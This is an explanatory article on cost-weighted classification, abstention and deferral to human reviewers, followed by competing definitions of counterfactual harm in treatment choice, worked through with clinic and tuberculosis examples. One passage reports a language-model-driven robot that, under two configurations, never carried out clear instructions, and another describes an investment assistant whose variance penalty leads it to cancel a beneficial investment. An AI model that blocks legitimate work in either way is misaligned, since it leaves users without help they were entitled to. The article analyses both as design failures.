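# Severity-weighted error costs in selective prediction and deferral to human experts

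## Error costs, abstention and handing cases to people

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as ill and healthy or fraudulent and legitimate. Its mistakes rarely do equal damage. A cancer screening system makes one error whether it clears a person with cancer or calls a healthy person back for another test, but only the missed cancer is likely to be fatal.

Cost-sensitive classification gives each kind of error a severity weight, which expresses how bad it is relative to other errors, and picks the answer with the lowest expected cost. Selective prediction lets the system abstain on some cases. If a human expert then decides those cases, this is usually called deferral. Cost-sensitive classification and selective prediction both go back to Chow (1957), who treated machine character recognition as a statistical inference problem and assigned weights to errors, rejections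 and correct readings.

### The cost of a wrong answer

Suppose a clinic screens people for a serious disease. The true state y is 1 if the person is ill and 0 if they are healthy. The system estimates the probability p that the person is ill, then gives an answer y', which is either "positive" or "negative". People who get a "positive" are treated, and people who get a "negative" are sent home. A false positive is a "positive" for a healthy person, and a false negative, or miss, is a "negative" for an ill one. The cost matrix lists the cost L(y, y') of each combination of true state and answer.

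| True state | Answer "negative" (y' = 0) | Answer "positive" (y' = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy (y = 0) | 0 | c_FP |
| Ill (y = 1) | c_FN | 0 |

The entries can measure wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*).

The expected cost of an answer is its cost in each true state, weighted by the probability of that state. "Positive" is wrong only if the person is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · c_FP. "Negative" is wrong only if the person is ill, which gives p · c_FN. "Positive" is therefore the cheaper answer when

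(1 − p) · c_FP < p · c_FN.

Adding p · c_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the threshold:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) applies the same steps to the decision to treat a patient. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) writes the threshold as 1/(1 + r), where r is the ratio c_FN/c_FP. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/3. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048, and the clinic treats a person whose chance of being healthy is 94%. Elkan regards the essence of the method as the fact that it can be right to act as if one class were true when the other is more probable. His example is a bank that declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

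Only the ratio of the costs matters for the decision. Multiplying every entry by ten changes only the unit. Adding the same constant to every entry shifts the baseline, which also has no effect provided that all entries share one baseline. Elkan shows how easily entries can end up with different baselines, using German credit records published by the Statlog project. The project set a cost of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for both correct answers. But a bank that refuses a loan holds the same cash whichever kind of customer it turned away, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. Suppose one bank meets one customer of each of the four kinds and ends up 4 units poorer, while another lends to four customers who all repay and ends up 4 units richer. The banks differ by 8 units, but the published costs give a difference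 of 6. This error makes the total wrong but doesn't change the decision on any single applicant, which depends only on the gap between the two answers in each true state. The choice of baseline matters much more in work on counterfactual harm, where outcomes are measured against what would have happened to the person under some default.

Doctors have used this threshold for decades without classifiers. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed five studies of tuberculosis, a disease for which test results often arrive after the decision to treat. Calculations from the harms of the disease and the drugs put the threshold for one common form at about 2% to 3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. A threshold t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, so the calculated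 thresholds imply a ratio between 32 and 49, while the physicians' thresholds imply a ratio between 1 and 4. One explanation de Rooij and colleagues offer is regret, since clinicians seem to judge harm they cause more severely than harm they fail to prevent.

Thresholds also fall as a miss becomes more dangerous. In a 2017 study, one of the five, Boyles and colleagues showed clinicians hypothetical patients with HIV and worked out the thresholds from the clinicians' choices. For hospital patients with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the threshold was 79.6% if the patient was stable and 3.4% if the patient was unstable.

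### Adding a reviewer

Now let the clinic send a person to a specialist who is always right and whose time costs c_r per case. There are three options, and for a person with probability p their expected costs are:

- "negative": p · c_FN
- "positive": (1 − p) · c_FP
- review: c_r

Answering "negative" has a lower expected cost than review when p is below c_r/c_FN, and answering "positive" does when p is above 1 − c_r/c_FP. Between these two boundaries, review has the lowest expected cost, so the clinic defers to the specialist. This is Chow's reject rule with unequal error costs.

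The band between the boundaries can be empty. It exists only if c_r/c_FN is smaller than 1 − c_r/c_FP, and solving that inequality for c_r gives

c_r < c_FP · c_FN / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the expected cost of the better automatic answer at the single threshold derived above, where that cost is highest and a perfect second opinion is therefore worth the most. If the specialist's fee is too high even there, no case is worth referring and the clinic goes back to one threshold. With both error costs at 1, the limit on the fee is 0.5. Raising c_FN to 20 while c_FP stays at 1 raises the limit to 20/21, about 0.95. However large c_FN becomes, the limit stays below c_FP, because the clinic could raise the alarm instead of paying for a review.

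With c_FP = c_FN = 1 and c_r = 0.2, the boundaries are 0.2 and 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same rejection cost to point out that the clinic need not know whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, only that it exceeds 0.8. If c_FN rises to 20, the lower boundary drops to 0.2/20 = 0.01 and the upper one stays at 0.8. The clinic then refers people with a 5% chance of illness to the specialist instead of sending them home.

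The band widens on one side only because the upper boundary separates "positive" from review, and neither option can produce a miss. The cost of a miss is absent from that comparison. It enters only where one of the options is to send the person home. (A specialist who sometimes overlooks the disease would bring c_FN into the price of review and could shift both boundaries.)

Medicine uses a similar band. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* describes how a new diagnostic test replaces the single treatment threshold with two. Testing is worthwhile only between them, where the result can change the decision. The test corresponds to the specialist, although de Rooij and colleagues' formulas also account for the test's errors.

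In a more general form, the cost of review depends on the true state. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies this form to robots that receive instructions through a language model and must execute them, ask a question or refuse. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20 and asking about it costs 2. Refusing a clear instruction costs 4 and asking about it costs 1. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute when the probability that the instruction is clear is above 18/19, refuse when it is below 2/5, and otherwise ask. Raising the cost of an unsafe execution from 20 to 100 moves the upper boundary to 98/99 and leaves the lower one at 2/5, so the robot asks more often but does not refuse more often. This is the clinic's result with the upper and lower boundaries exchanged.

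### Coverage, selective risk and accuracy

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a selective system as a prediction function that produces an answer and a selection function that determines whether the system gives it. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases. A system can usually lower its selective risk by answering fewer cases, so neither measure is very informative without the other.

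*READY or Not* (2026), which deals with the deployment of AI agents in companies, objects to judging a system by its abstention rate because the rate doesn't show how the remaining cases turn out. When a system defers cases to a person, the evaluation also has to include that reviewer. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats abstention as the special case of deferral with a single expert and a constant cost.

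Suppose the clinic screens 1,000 people. The system gives 600 a probability of illness of 0.005, 200 a probability of 0.05, 100 a probability of 0.3, 50 a probability of 0.6 and 50 a probability of 0.9. These probabilities are correct, so the groups contain 3, 10, 30, 30 and 45 ill people. With c_FP = 1 and c_r = 0.2, the four rules derived so far give the following results.

| Rule | People reviewed | False positives | Misses | Error rate among answered cases | Total cost if c_FN = 1 | Total cost if c_FN = 20 |
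|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5, no review | 0 | 25 | 43 | 6.8% | 68 | 885 |
| Threshold 0.048, no review | 0 | 285 | 3 | 28.8% | 288 | 345 |
| Review from 0.2 to 0.8 | 150 | 5 | 13 | 2.1% | 48 | 295 |
| Review from 0.01 to 0.8 | 350 | 5 | 3 | 1.2% | 78 | 135 |

Without a reviewer, giving misses more weight lowers accuracy. Lowering the threshold to 0.048 prevents 40 misses but adds 260 false alarms, so accuracy falls from 93.2% to 71.2%, while the cost at c_FN = 20 falls by more than half. With a reviewer, accuracy on the answered cases rises, but coverage drops from 85% under equal costs to 65%. The selective risk also depends on the weights. For the band from 0.2 to 0.8, the same answers give a risk of 0.02 if every error counts as 1 and 0.31 if a miss counts as 20.

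Accuracy is the special case in which all errors have the same cost. If both costs are 1, the expected cost of an answer is the probability that it is wrong, so the most probable answer has the lowest expected cost. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) likewise notes that the ordinary 0–1 loss treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. Elkan adds that standard learning algorithms, which aim at accuracy, implicitly use a threshold of 0.5.

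In *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2022) give a correct answer the value 1, a rejected case 0 and a wrong answer −k. They find that ranking models by plain accuracy makes another assumption, that k is zero, which means a wrong answer is no worse than passing the case to a person. In the clinic with equal error costs, a right answer saves the review fee of 0.2 and a wrong one costs 0.8 more than a review, so k is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Answering is then better than review only if the probability of being right exceeds 4/5, which is the upper boundary found earlier.

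Some organisations cannot assign a cost to a review. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts Chow's cost-based rule with a model that Pietraszek proposed in 2005, which maximises coverage while keeping selective risk below a chosen target. An organisation using Pietraszek's model does not need to set a review cost, but it still has to choose the risk target.

Another way to judge the fee is to compare it with a break-even price for the whole policy, which Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) compute in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* by dividing the error costs that deferral avoids by the amount of deferral. In the clinic with c_FN = 20, errors cost 345 without review and 65 with the wide band. The 350 reviews therefore save 280, which gives a break-even price of 0.8 per review. This is below the single-case limit of 0.95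 because most people in the band are not at the point of greatest doubt.

### Why the probabilities must be right

Every boundary so far is defined in terms of p, so it holds only if the system's probabilities are calibrated. In a calibrated system, about 5% of the cases given a probability of 0.05 turn out to belong to the serious class.

Suppose the clinic's system is overconfident and gives the 200 people at 0.05 a probability of 0.008 instead. With equal costs, the clinic still sends them home, because both values are below 0.2. With c_FN = 20, 0.008 falls below the boundary of 0.01, so the clinic skips 200 reviews. This saves 40 but misses ten more ill people, at a cost of 200, and the total rises from 135 to 295. Heavy severity weights move the boundary towards zero, where a difference of a few percentage points decides whether an ill person sees a doctor, and only a large sample can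 check the estimates.

Errors in estimated probabilities are common. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, which treat a case's features as independent of one another within each class, tend to produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although they often rank cases correctly. He suggests looking for a threshold that works on real data instead of using the theoretical one. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In experiments by Sayin and colleagues, simple, well-calibrated models often delivered more value than complex models that were hard to calibrate.

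But calibration is not enough. A system that gives all 1,000 people a probability of 0.118 is perfectly calibrated, since 118 of them are ill, but useless. The rule would send everyone to the specialist for a total of 200, compared with 135 for the system that distinguishes between people. Rabanser (2025) makes the related point in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot repair errors in ranking. If healthy people receive higher scores than ill ones, a correction that stretches or squeezes the scale leaves them in the wrong order.

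A good decision rule can fail when its probability estimates are coarse, as happened in one version of Derner's robot system. It asked the language model to classify each instruction ten times and turned the votes into probabilities, reserving a little probability for categories that received no votes. Most votes were unanimous, so the size of that reserve determined whether the robot ever acted. With two of six model configurations, it never carried out a clear instruction, at a cost of 0.49 per item on an external set of smart-home commands. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk cut the cost to 0.13 and 0.09. Derner chose the range of variants and the selection rule after seeing test results, so the size of the gain is less certain than the reason for the failure, which follows from the algebra.

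Another option is to build the costs into training. By Elkan's formula, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, training on only one in 20 of the healthy examples makes a threshold of 0.5 suit those costs. He advises against relying on this, because rebalancing changes standard Bayesian and decision-tree classifiers very little. He recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. Derner also applies the costs after training, so an operator who changes the cost table can recompute every decision from the stored probabilities without retraining.

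### What a cost can attach to

Whether the 20 is assigned to the disease or to the mistake matters when there are more than two classes, but not in the clinic, where each true state has only one wrong answer.

One scheme assigns a cost to each true class, so any error on a melanoma has a cost of 20, whatever the wrong answer was. This needs only one number per class, but it treats calling the melanoma harmless the same as calling it another cancer that would also bring the patient to a specialist. Assigning a cost to each pair of true and predicted labels separates these two errors but requires a much longer table, because ten classes have 90 possible errors. Derner's table uses such pairs. A robot should refuse both infeasible and unsafe instructions, but executing an infeasible one has a cost of 3 and executing an unsafe one has a cost of 20.

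Costs can also differ from case to case. Elkan's bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment, because it may prevent further fraud, and loses $20 in goodwill by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. To maximize its expected return, the bank should refuse a payment of $50 if the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a payment of $1,000 if it is above about 4%, so a single threshold would be wrong for nearly all payments. The cost of a new case may also be unknown. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, cites work with Bianca Zadrozny in which the system has to estimate both the probability and the cost.

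The same arithmetic applies to a choice between drugs, a fraud alert or the offer of a kidney, but there the weights may come from a law, a survey or a researcher's guess, and the specialist may be tired, mistaken or already busy. Each case requires working out how the weights change the rule for answering, abstaining or deferring, and how that change affects accuracy.

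## Choosing between medical treatments by the harm they cause

The screening clinic's costs depended on a patient's condition and the system's answer, but not on what would have happened to the patient otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that this counterfactual outcome matters when a doctor or a machine chooses a treatment.

In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The numbers of survivors per 1,000 patients are as follows.

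| Option | Survivors among the 500 who would survive untreated | Survivors among the 500 who would die untreated | All survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Treatment 1 | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Treatment 2 | 400 | 400 | 800 |

Treatment 1 has a survival rate of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as treatment 2, so a system that compares recovery rates would rate them equally. Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived. They offer no survey to support this, but it is consistent with de Rooij and colleagues' suggestion that regret is one reason for physicians' high tuberculosis thresholds.

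Suppose survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and harm is measured against a default of leaving the patient untreated. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 because everyone who would survive untreated also survives it. Under treatment 2, a patient has a 0.5 chance of being someone who would have survived untreated and a 0.2 chance of dying from the drug. Assuming the drug is equally likely to kill patients whether or not they would have survived untreated, the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But treatment 2 saves 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of all patients from the disease, while treatment 1 saves 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

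### Harm, benefit and harm aversion

Philosophers call this way of measuring harm the counterfactual comparative account. It holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues compare the action with a stated default, which need not be inaction. The default might be a placebo for a new drug, the usual clinical procedure for a charge of negligence, and, for people who choose from a machine's shortlist of labels, working without it.

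Let a be the action, ā the default, x the facts known about the patient and o the outcome, with utility U(a, x, o). Once a doctor has taken action a and seen outcome o, the counterfactual harm is

h(a, x, o) = Σ P(o* under ā | a, x, o) · max{0, U(ā, x, o*) − U(a, x, o)}.

The sum covers every outcome o* the patient might have had under the default, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The maximum sets the harm to zero wherever the default would have been no better. If a patient dies after treatment 2, the chance that he would have survived untreated is 0.5, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die after treatment 2, the expected harm before treatment is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, as before. Benefit, b, has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

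Richens and colleagues prove that harm and benefit together account for the whole difference in expected utility between an action and the default:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a].

If the action gives a patient utility u and the default would have given her u*, her benefit is max(0, u − u*) and her harm is max(0, u* − u). Her benefit minus her harm is therefore always u − u*, and averaging over patients gives the theorem. In the example, both treatments raise survival by 0.3. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1.

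It follows that anyone who maximises expected utility will accept one more unit of harm in exchange for one more unit of benefit. To change this rate of exchange, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty and maximise the harm-penalised utility

V = U − γh,

where γ is the harm aversion. By the theorem, the expected value of V is E[U | ā] + E[b | a] − (1 + γ) · E[h | a], so each extra unit of harm now needs 1 + γ extra units of benefit to justify it. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1γ. Any positive γ therefore favours treatment 1, and the choice costs no lives.

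Penalizing harm can lead the doctor to choose the treatment under which more patients die. Suppose a better version of treatment 2 cured 90% of patients and killed 10%. Its survival rate would be 0.9 and its expected harm 0.05, for a score of 0.9 − 0.05γ. When γ is greater than 2, this score is below treatment 1's 0.8, so the doctor chooses treatment 1, and 100 more of every 1,000 patients die.

U measures the size of a loss. If U counts years of life, an action that shortens a patient's life by ten years does ten times as much harm as one that shortens it by one year, whatever the value of γ. Harm aversion, γ, applies equally to large and small losses, and sets how much worse it is to cause a loss than to forgo a gain of the same size. A hospital should change U if it thinks its current scale understates how bad paralysis is, and raise γ if it wants its doctors to be more careful about causing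 any injury.

### Why a higher cost for some deaths is not enough

A simpler remedy is to keep an ordinary cost table but penalize a death after treatment 2 more than a death after treatment 1. This gives the right choice in the example but fails if the drugs' effects are reversed. Suppose that with a new strain of the disease, treatment 1 kills 20% of patients and treatment 2 is harmless. Both still have a survival rate of 0.8, so the larger penalty for deaths after treatment 2 steers doctors towards treatment 1, the harmful drug.

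Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and causes less harm. Their result covers any objective that depends only on the action, the patient's circumstances and the actual outcome. When a default and two other actions are available, some change in the distribution of outcomes will make such an objective favour a strictly harmful action, even if the system retrains after the change. The proof assumes only that the patient never prefers one action's worst outcome to another's best. The harm-penalised utility never favours a strictly harmful action when γ is positive. These results don't show how often such changes occur in a real hospital.

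Risk aversion also fails as a substitute, because it penalises variation from any source. Richens and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. If the assistant penalises variance, it never chooses the trade. With a strong enough penalty, it cancels the investment and lowers Alice's expected return, because it is penalised for the market's swings as if it had caused them. If it instead penalises harm relative to leaving the investment alone, it never lowers her expected return, and the trade carries no penalty because it leaves her $10 better off in every case.

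### The dose of an antipsychotic

Richens and colleagues applied the harm-penalised utility to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a model, based on a meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials, that estimates how much symptoms improve at each daily dose. Utility was the improvement in symptoms, and the default was a dose of zero.

The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With γ = 100, which requires 101 units of benefit for each unit of harm, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues defend such a high γ by arguing that medicine demands a high ratio of benefit to harm. Compared with 19.3 mg, a slightly lower dose halved the expected harm and reduced the improvement by 0.2%, and a still lower dose cut harm by 90% and reduced the improvement by 2%.

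The harm–benefit theorem helps to explain why harm could be reduced with so little loss of benefit. The expected utility curve is flat at the best dose, so lowering the dose slightly reduces benefit and harm by almost the same amount. If total harm is small compared with total benefit, that amount is a large share of the harm but a tiny share of the benefit. Harm must be small for this drug, because 17.3 mg still scores better than no drug when γ is 100.

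Penalizing variance also lowers the dose in this model. Richens and colleagues then changed the model so that untreated patients' outcomes varied widely and higher doses reduced the variation. In the changed model, penalizing variance led to a dose that was less effective and more harmful than the dose with the greatest expected improvement.

These figures all come from calculations, and no patient received a different dose because of them. They also depend on how each patient's response at one dose relates to the same patient's response at zero dose. The model sets that relation by giving the patient the same random terms at both doses. A trial cannot check this, because each patient is in only one group at a time.

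### What a trial cannot reveal

Large trials of the two treatments in the original example would give the same results, with 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients surviving. The different harm figures, 0 and 0.1, come from the example's description of how the drugs work.

*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) shows how much a trial can establish. It divides patients into four groups by what would happen to them with and without treatment, and assigns a gain or loss to treating a patient in each group.

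| | Would survive untreated | Would die untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive if treated | Harmless: −c | Useful: u_g − c |
| Would die if treated | Harmful: −u_l − c | Useless: −c |

Here c is the cost of the treatment, u_g the gain from saving a patient and u_l the loss from killing one. These utilities are counterfactual because they depend on what would happen to a patient both with and without treatment, and they are asymmetric if u_l differs from u_g. An ordinary utility would assign the same value to the harmful and useless cases, because the treated patient dies in both.

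Let τ be the rise in the survival rate due to treatment and e the share of patients in the harmful group. Treatment saves the useful group and kills the harmful one, so the useful group's share must be τ + e. With c = 0, u_g = 1 and u_l = 1 + γ, the expected gain from treating is

(τ + e) − (1 + γ) · e = τ − γe.

If γ is zero, the decision does not depend on e, and the doctor can make it from the trial data alone. Otherwise the doctor also needs to know e, which cannot be learned from any trial.

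A trial does limit e. It cannot exceed the share of patients who survive untreated or the share who die when treated, which are 0.5 and 0.2 in the example, so e is at most 0.2. The lower limit is 0, since treatment raises survival overall. Treatment 2's value of 0.1 is halfway between these limits. At the lower limit, the drug kills only patients who would have died of the disease anyway, and at the upper limit it kills only patients who would have recovered.

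With τ = 0.3, the gain from treating lies between 0.3 − 0.2γ and 0.3. Up to γ = 1.5, treating cannot do worse than not treating. Beyond that, Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the policy with the smallest possible worst-case loss relative to some comparison policy, and the comparison changes the answer:

- If the comparison is to treat nobody, the doctor should treat only up to γ = 1.5, because above that treatment might do worse.
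- If the comparison is to treat everybody, the doctor should treat at any γ, because e might be 0.
- If the comparison is an ideal policy that knows e, the doctor should treat up to γ = 3. At that point, treating wrongly could lose 0.2 × 3 − 0.3 = 0.3, and withholding treatment wrongly could also lose 0.3.

The limits on e vary with patients' characteristics, so the method estimates, for each kind of patient, whether treatment raises survival and whether more patients would survive either way than die either way. It learns the policy from these classifications. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the classification errors bound how far the learned policy can fall short. They applied the method to right heart catheterization, an invasive diagnostic procedure, and found that the learned rules varied substantially with the utilities and the comparison policy. A rule that limited the share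 of patients it might harm had a larger share it might fail to save.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) instead assumes the missing relation. It studies treatments that a doctor chooses repeatedly over time. In its illustration, four patients choose between surgery and medication twice. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but harms patients in half of cases. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and harms them in a quarter. Li and colleagues subtract a penalty for the probability of harm, which they estimate with a copula, a formula that combines two separate distributions into one using an assumed correlation.

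The estimated probability of harm depends heavily on the assumed correlation between a patient's outcomes with and without treatment. Suppose a treatment improves the average outcome by 1, and outcomes with and without it are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. By Li and colleagues' formula, the probability of harm is about 24% if the two outcomes are uncorrelated and about 1% if their correlation is 0.9. No data can determine which correlation is right, and Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis over a plausible range.

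### A rival definition that starts from causes

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) say that an action harms a person if her utility is lower than a default utility, the level she could reasonably expect, and if the action, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. They call the harm strict if the alternative also would not have left her even worse off. They reject the simpler definition of harm as a worse outcome than the default action would have brought.

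Beckers and colleagues use Joseph Halpern's earlier definition of a cause, which depends on whether the outcome would have changed with a different action while some other facts stay as they actually were. They illustrate its purpose with a story from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack and a cannonball strikes his body a millisecond later. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so simply comparing what happens with and without the heart attack shows no harm. But if we remove the heart attack and hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

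Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by leaving out some of the routes through which an action affects a person. In a similar case, where Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, they ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve and find that Alice harmed Bob. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom, because the theory doesn't determine which routes to leave out.

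*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives different figures for the two treatments. It defines harm as the gap between the person's actual utility and either the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower. The default here is the utility of a cured patient. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, so its harm is 0.2. This includes the half who would have died of the disease anyway, because the drug killed them first. Treatment 1 leaves 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of patients to die of the disease. If the two drugs' effects are independent, treatment 2 would have cured 80% of these patients, so choosing treatment 1 caused 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients to die, a harm of 0.16. Treatment 1 is still less harmful, but by 0.04 instead of 0.1.

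Beckers and colleagues consider the no-treatment default a serious mistake. Under that default, doctors who treat nobody harm nobody, so minimising harm would favour doing nothing over treatment 2, even though 300 more of every 1,000 patients would die. Their own definition avoids this by counting harm from withholding treatment. By the same arithmetic, an untreated patient who dies had a 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 92% chance that at least one of the drugs would have cured him, so giving no treatment has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46. The objection is weaker against the harm-penalised utility, which also counts survival. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1γ, so the objection stands only if γ is above 3, when doing nothing scores higher.

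They also point out that, under the formula, a default action can never count as harmful. A doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction has surely harmed him, but if following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the question implies a different default. Asking whether the drug harmed the patient means comparing it with no drug, while asking whether a doctor harmed a patient by neglecting him means comparing the neglect with the treatment that the guidelines require. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default.

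Beckers and colleagues have no general method for choosing the default utility, and think their definition should reflect disagreement about it. In one of their examples, medication keeps a patient stable but uncured, while surgery will probably cure him but may kill him. If the default is full health and the risk of death is below one half, surgery minimises expected harm. If the patient has grown used to his condition and stable health is the default, medication causes no harm and surgery might, so he should stay on medication.

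Richens and colleagues argue in turn that Halpern's causal definition counts harmless decisions as harmful. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning in a river while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier is shot dead. He would have died either way. But Halpern's definition allows us to suppose that the officer attempts the rescue and the first sharpshooter still doesn't shoot. The soldier would then live, so the officer's decision counts as harm.

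A related difficulty is that the 16% figure for treatment 1 depends on which other treatments exist. It counts a doctor as having harmed a patient if another drug would have happened to work for him, even though that drug kills one patient in five. Richens and colleagues also object that the causal definition takes too much computation for large models and cannot handle a continuous range of doses like the one for aripiprazole. Beckers and colleagues prove that the computation is hard in general, but expect most practical models to be small enough for it to be feasible.

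### Three tuberculosis treatments in a circle

Both definitions so far account for how much a person loses. Many statisticians use a simpler measure, the probability that a treatment leaves a patient worse off than the current standard of care. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that this measure can rank treatments in a circle.

The hypothetical patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. Six outcomes have utilities from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

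| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1), probability 1/6 | Latent tuberculosis (4), probability 5/6 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), probability 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), probability 1/2 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), probability 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), probability 1/6 | 3.5 |

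A clinic that currently gives no treatment is considering strong antibiotics. These harm a patient who would keep latent tuberculosis if untreated but would develop the extensively resistant form on the drugs. The probability of keeping latent tuberculosis if untreated is 5/6, and the probability of developing the resistant form on the drugs is 1/2, so the drugs harm at least 5/6 + 1/2 − 1 = 1/3 of patients and at most 1/2. Everyone else benefits, so the drugs help at least as many patients as they harm, and the clinic adopts them.

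It then considers weak antibiotics. Compared with the strong ones, these harm a patient who would develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis on the weak drugs (5/6) but would recover on the strong ones (1/2). The limits are again 1/3 and 1/2, so the clinic switches a second time.

Compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm patients who would develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis on the drugs (5/6 of patients) and keep latent tuberculosis without them (also 5/6). At least 5/6 + 5/6 − 1 = 2/3 of patients meet both conditions, and at most 5/6 do. The clinic has switched treatments twice, each time without harming more people than it helped, and now gives one that leaves at least two-thirds of its patients worse off than no treatment would.

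Sawant and Stensrud say the problem arises because the rule counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses. Under the rule, saving a sixth of patients from death counts the same as sparing a sixth of them some nausea. They built the example to show the circle as clearly as possible, but it does not need an unusual link between a patient's outcomes under different treatments. The example fails only if the patients who do worst under one option are exactly those who do best under another.

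A heavier weight on harm can stop the clinic from switching, but its choice then depends on which treatment it starts with. If a harmed patient counts more than twice as much as one who benefits, strong antibiotics fail the test against no treatment, and weak antibiotics fail it against strong ones. No treatment also fails against strong antibiotics, since it would harm at least half of patients and help at most half. A clinic that starts with no treatment or strong antibiotics therefore keeps what it has. One that starts with weak antibiotics may still switch to no treatment, which helps between two and five times as many patients as it harms. If the weight on harm is above five, that clinic also keeps what it has.

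### One default gives one score

With one fixed default, the harm-penalised utility gives every treatment a single score, E[U] − γ · E[h]. Ranking treatments by this score cannot produce circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

However, the ranking now depends on the default. The next table gives the expected harm of each tuberculosis treatment under each possible default, using the utilities from 1 to 6 and assuming that a patient's outcomes under different treatments are independent.

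| Default | Harm of no treatment | Harm of strong antibiotics | Harm of weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Strong antibiotics | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Weak antibiotics | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0 |

All three treatments have an expected utility of 3.5, so the default ranks first for any positive γ. This holds without assuming independence, because switching between treatments with equal expected utility causes as much harm as benefit, and here every switch changes every patient's outcome.

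A clinic following the rule that Richens and colleagues propose could also update its default each time it adopts a new treatment, as the clinic in Sawant and Stensrud's example did. It would still never return to a treatment it had abandoned. The current default causes no harm by definition, so its score is its expected utility. A new treatment can beat that score after the harm penalty only if its own expected utility is higher. Every switch therefore raises expected utility, so an abandoned treatment always has lower expected utility than the current one. Sawant and Stensrud's example is a strong argument against ranking treatments by the probability of harm, but it does not refute Richens and colleagues' rule.

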